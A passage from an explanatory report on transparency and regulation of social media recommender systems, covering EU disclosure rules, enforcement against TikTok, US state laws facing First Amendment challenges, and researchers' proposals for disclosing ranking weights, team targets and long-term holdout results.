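In practice, the disclosures contain little information about weights. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, most platforms listed the signals they used without saying which mattered most. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weighting, and both said that engagement signals counted the most. None disclosed the measures it used to judge a recommender system's success. X has since published its weights, but other platforms have not. The feeds that platforms offer under Article 38 are often hard to find, and few people use them.

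Enforcement has been slow. By March 2025 the European Commission had requested information and opened several investigations involving recommender systems, but had resolved none of them. In 2026 it issued the two sets of preliminary findings against TikTok described earlier, on addictive design and on the weight of viewing time. The findings on viewing time show that a regulator can use the law to challenge a particular signal in a ranking formula.

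American law is less settled. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement. They must also disclose any experiment on more than 1,000 users, including its negative effects. Such laws face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A federal appeals court found that a California law requiring disclosures about content moderation probably violated the amendment. Another federal court let California restrict algorithmic feeds for minors. It distinguished rules that express a point of view from functions such as maximising time spent.

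Moehring and colleagues wrote their proposals with these legal limits in mind. The proposals would require platforms to publish every term in the ranking formula and which quarter of the weights (quartile) each term's weight falls in. Companies could keep the exact numbers secret. But in a formula with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 15 and 30, raising the last to 300 could transform the feed without changing any weight's quartile. Quartiles would be more useful for seeing what a platform rewards than for checking changes to its weights.

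Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms disclose how they measure long-term value to users and what targets they set for the teams that design ranking. The targets may be more revealing, because if a team's only targets are comments and time spent, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it will keep a correction that lowers either. A company could publish one set of targets and use another, so the researchers recommend independent audits.

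Third, they propose that platforms continuously run holdouts that last at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an outside auditor check them. Publishing the results would give companies a reason to care about slow effects. Twelve months may still be too short for some corrections, since the published benefit of Facebook's quality terms was measured after two years.
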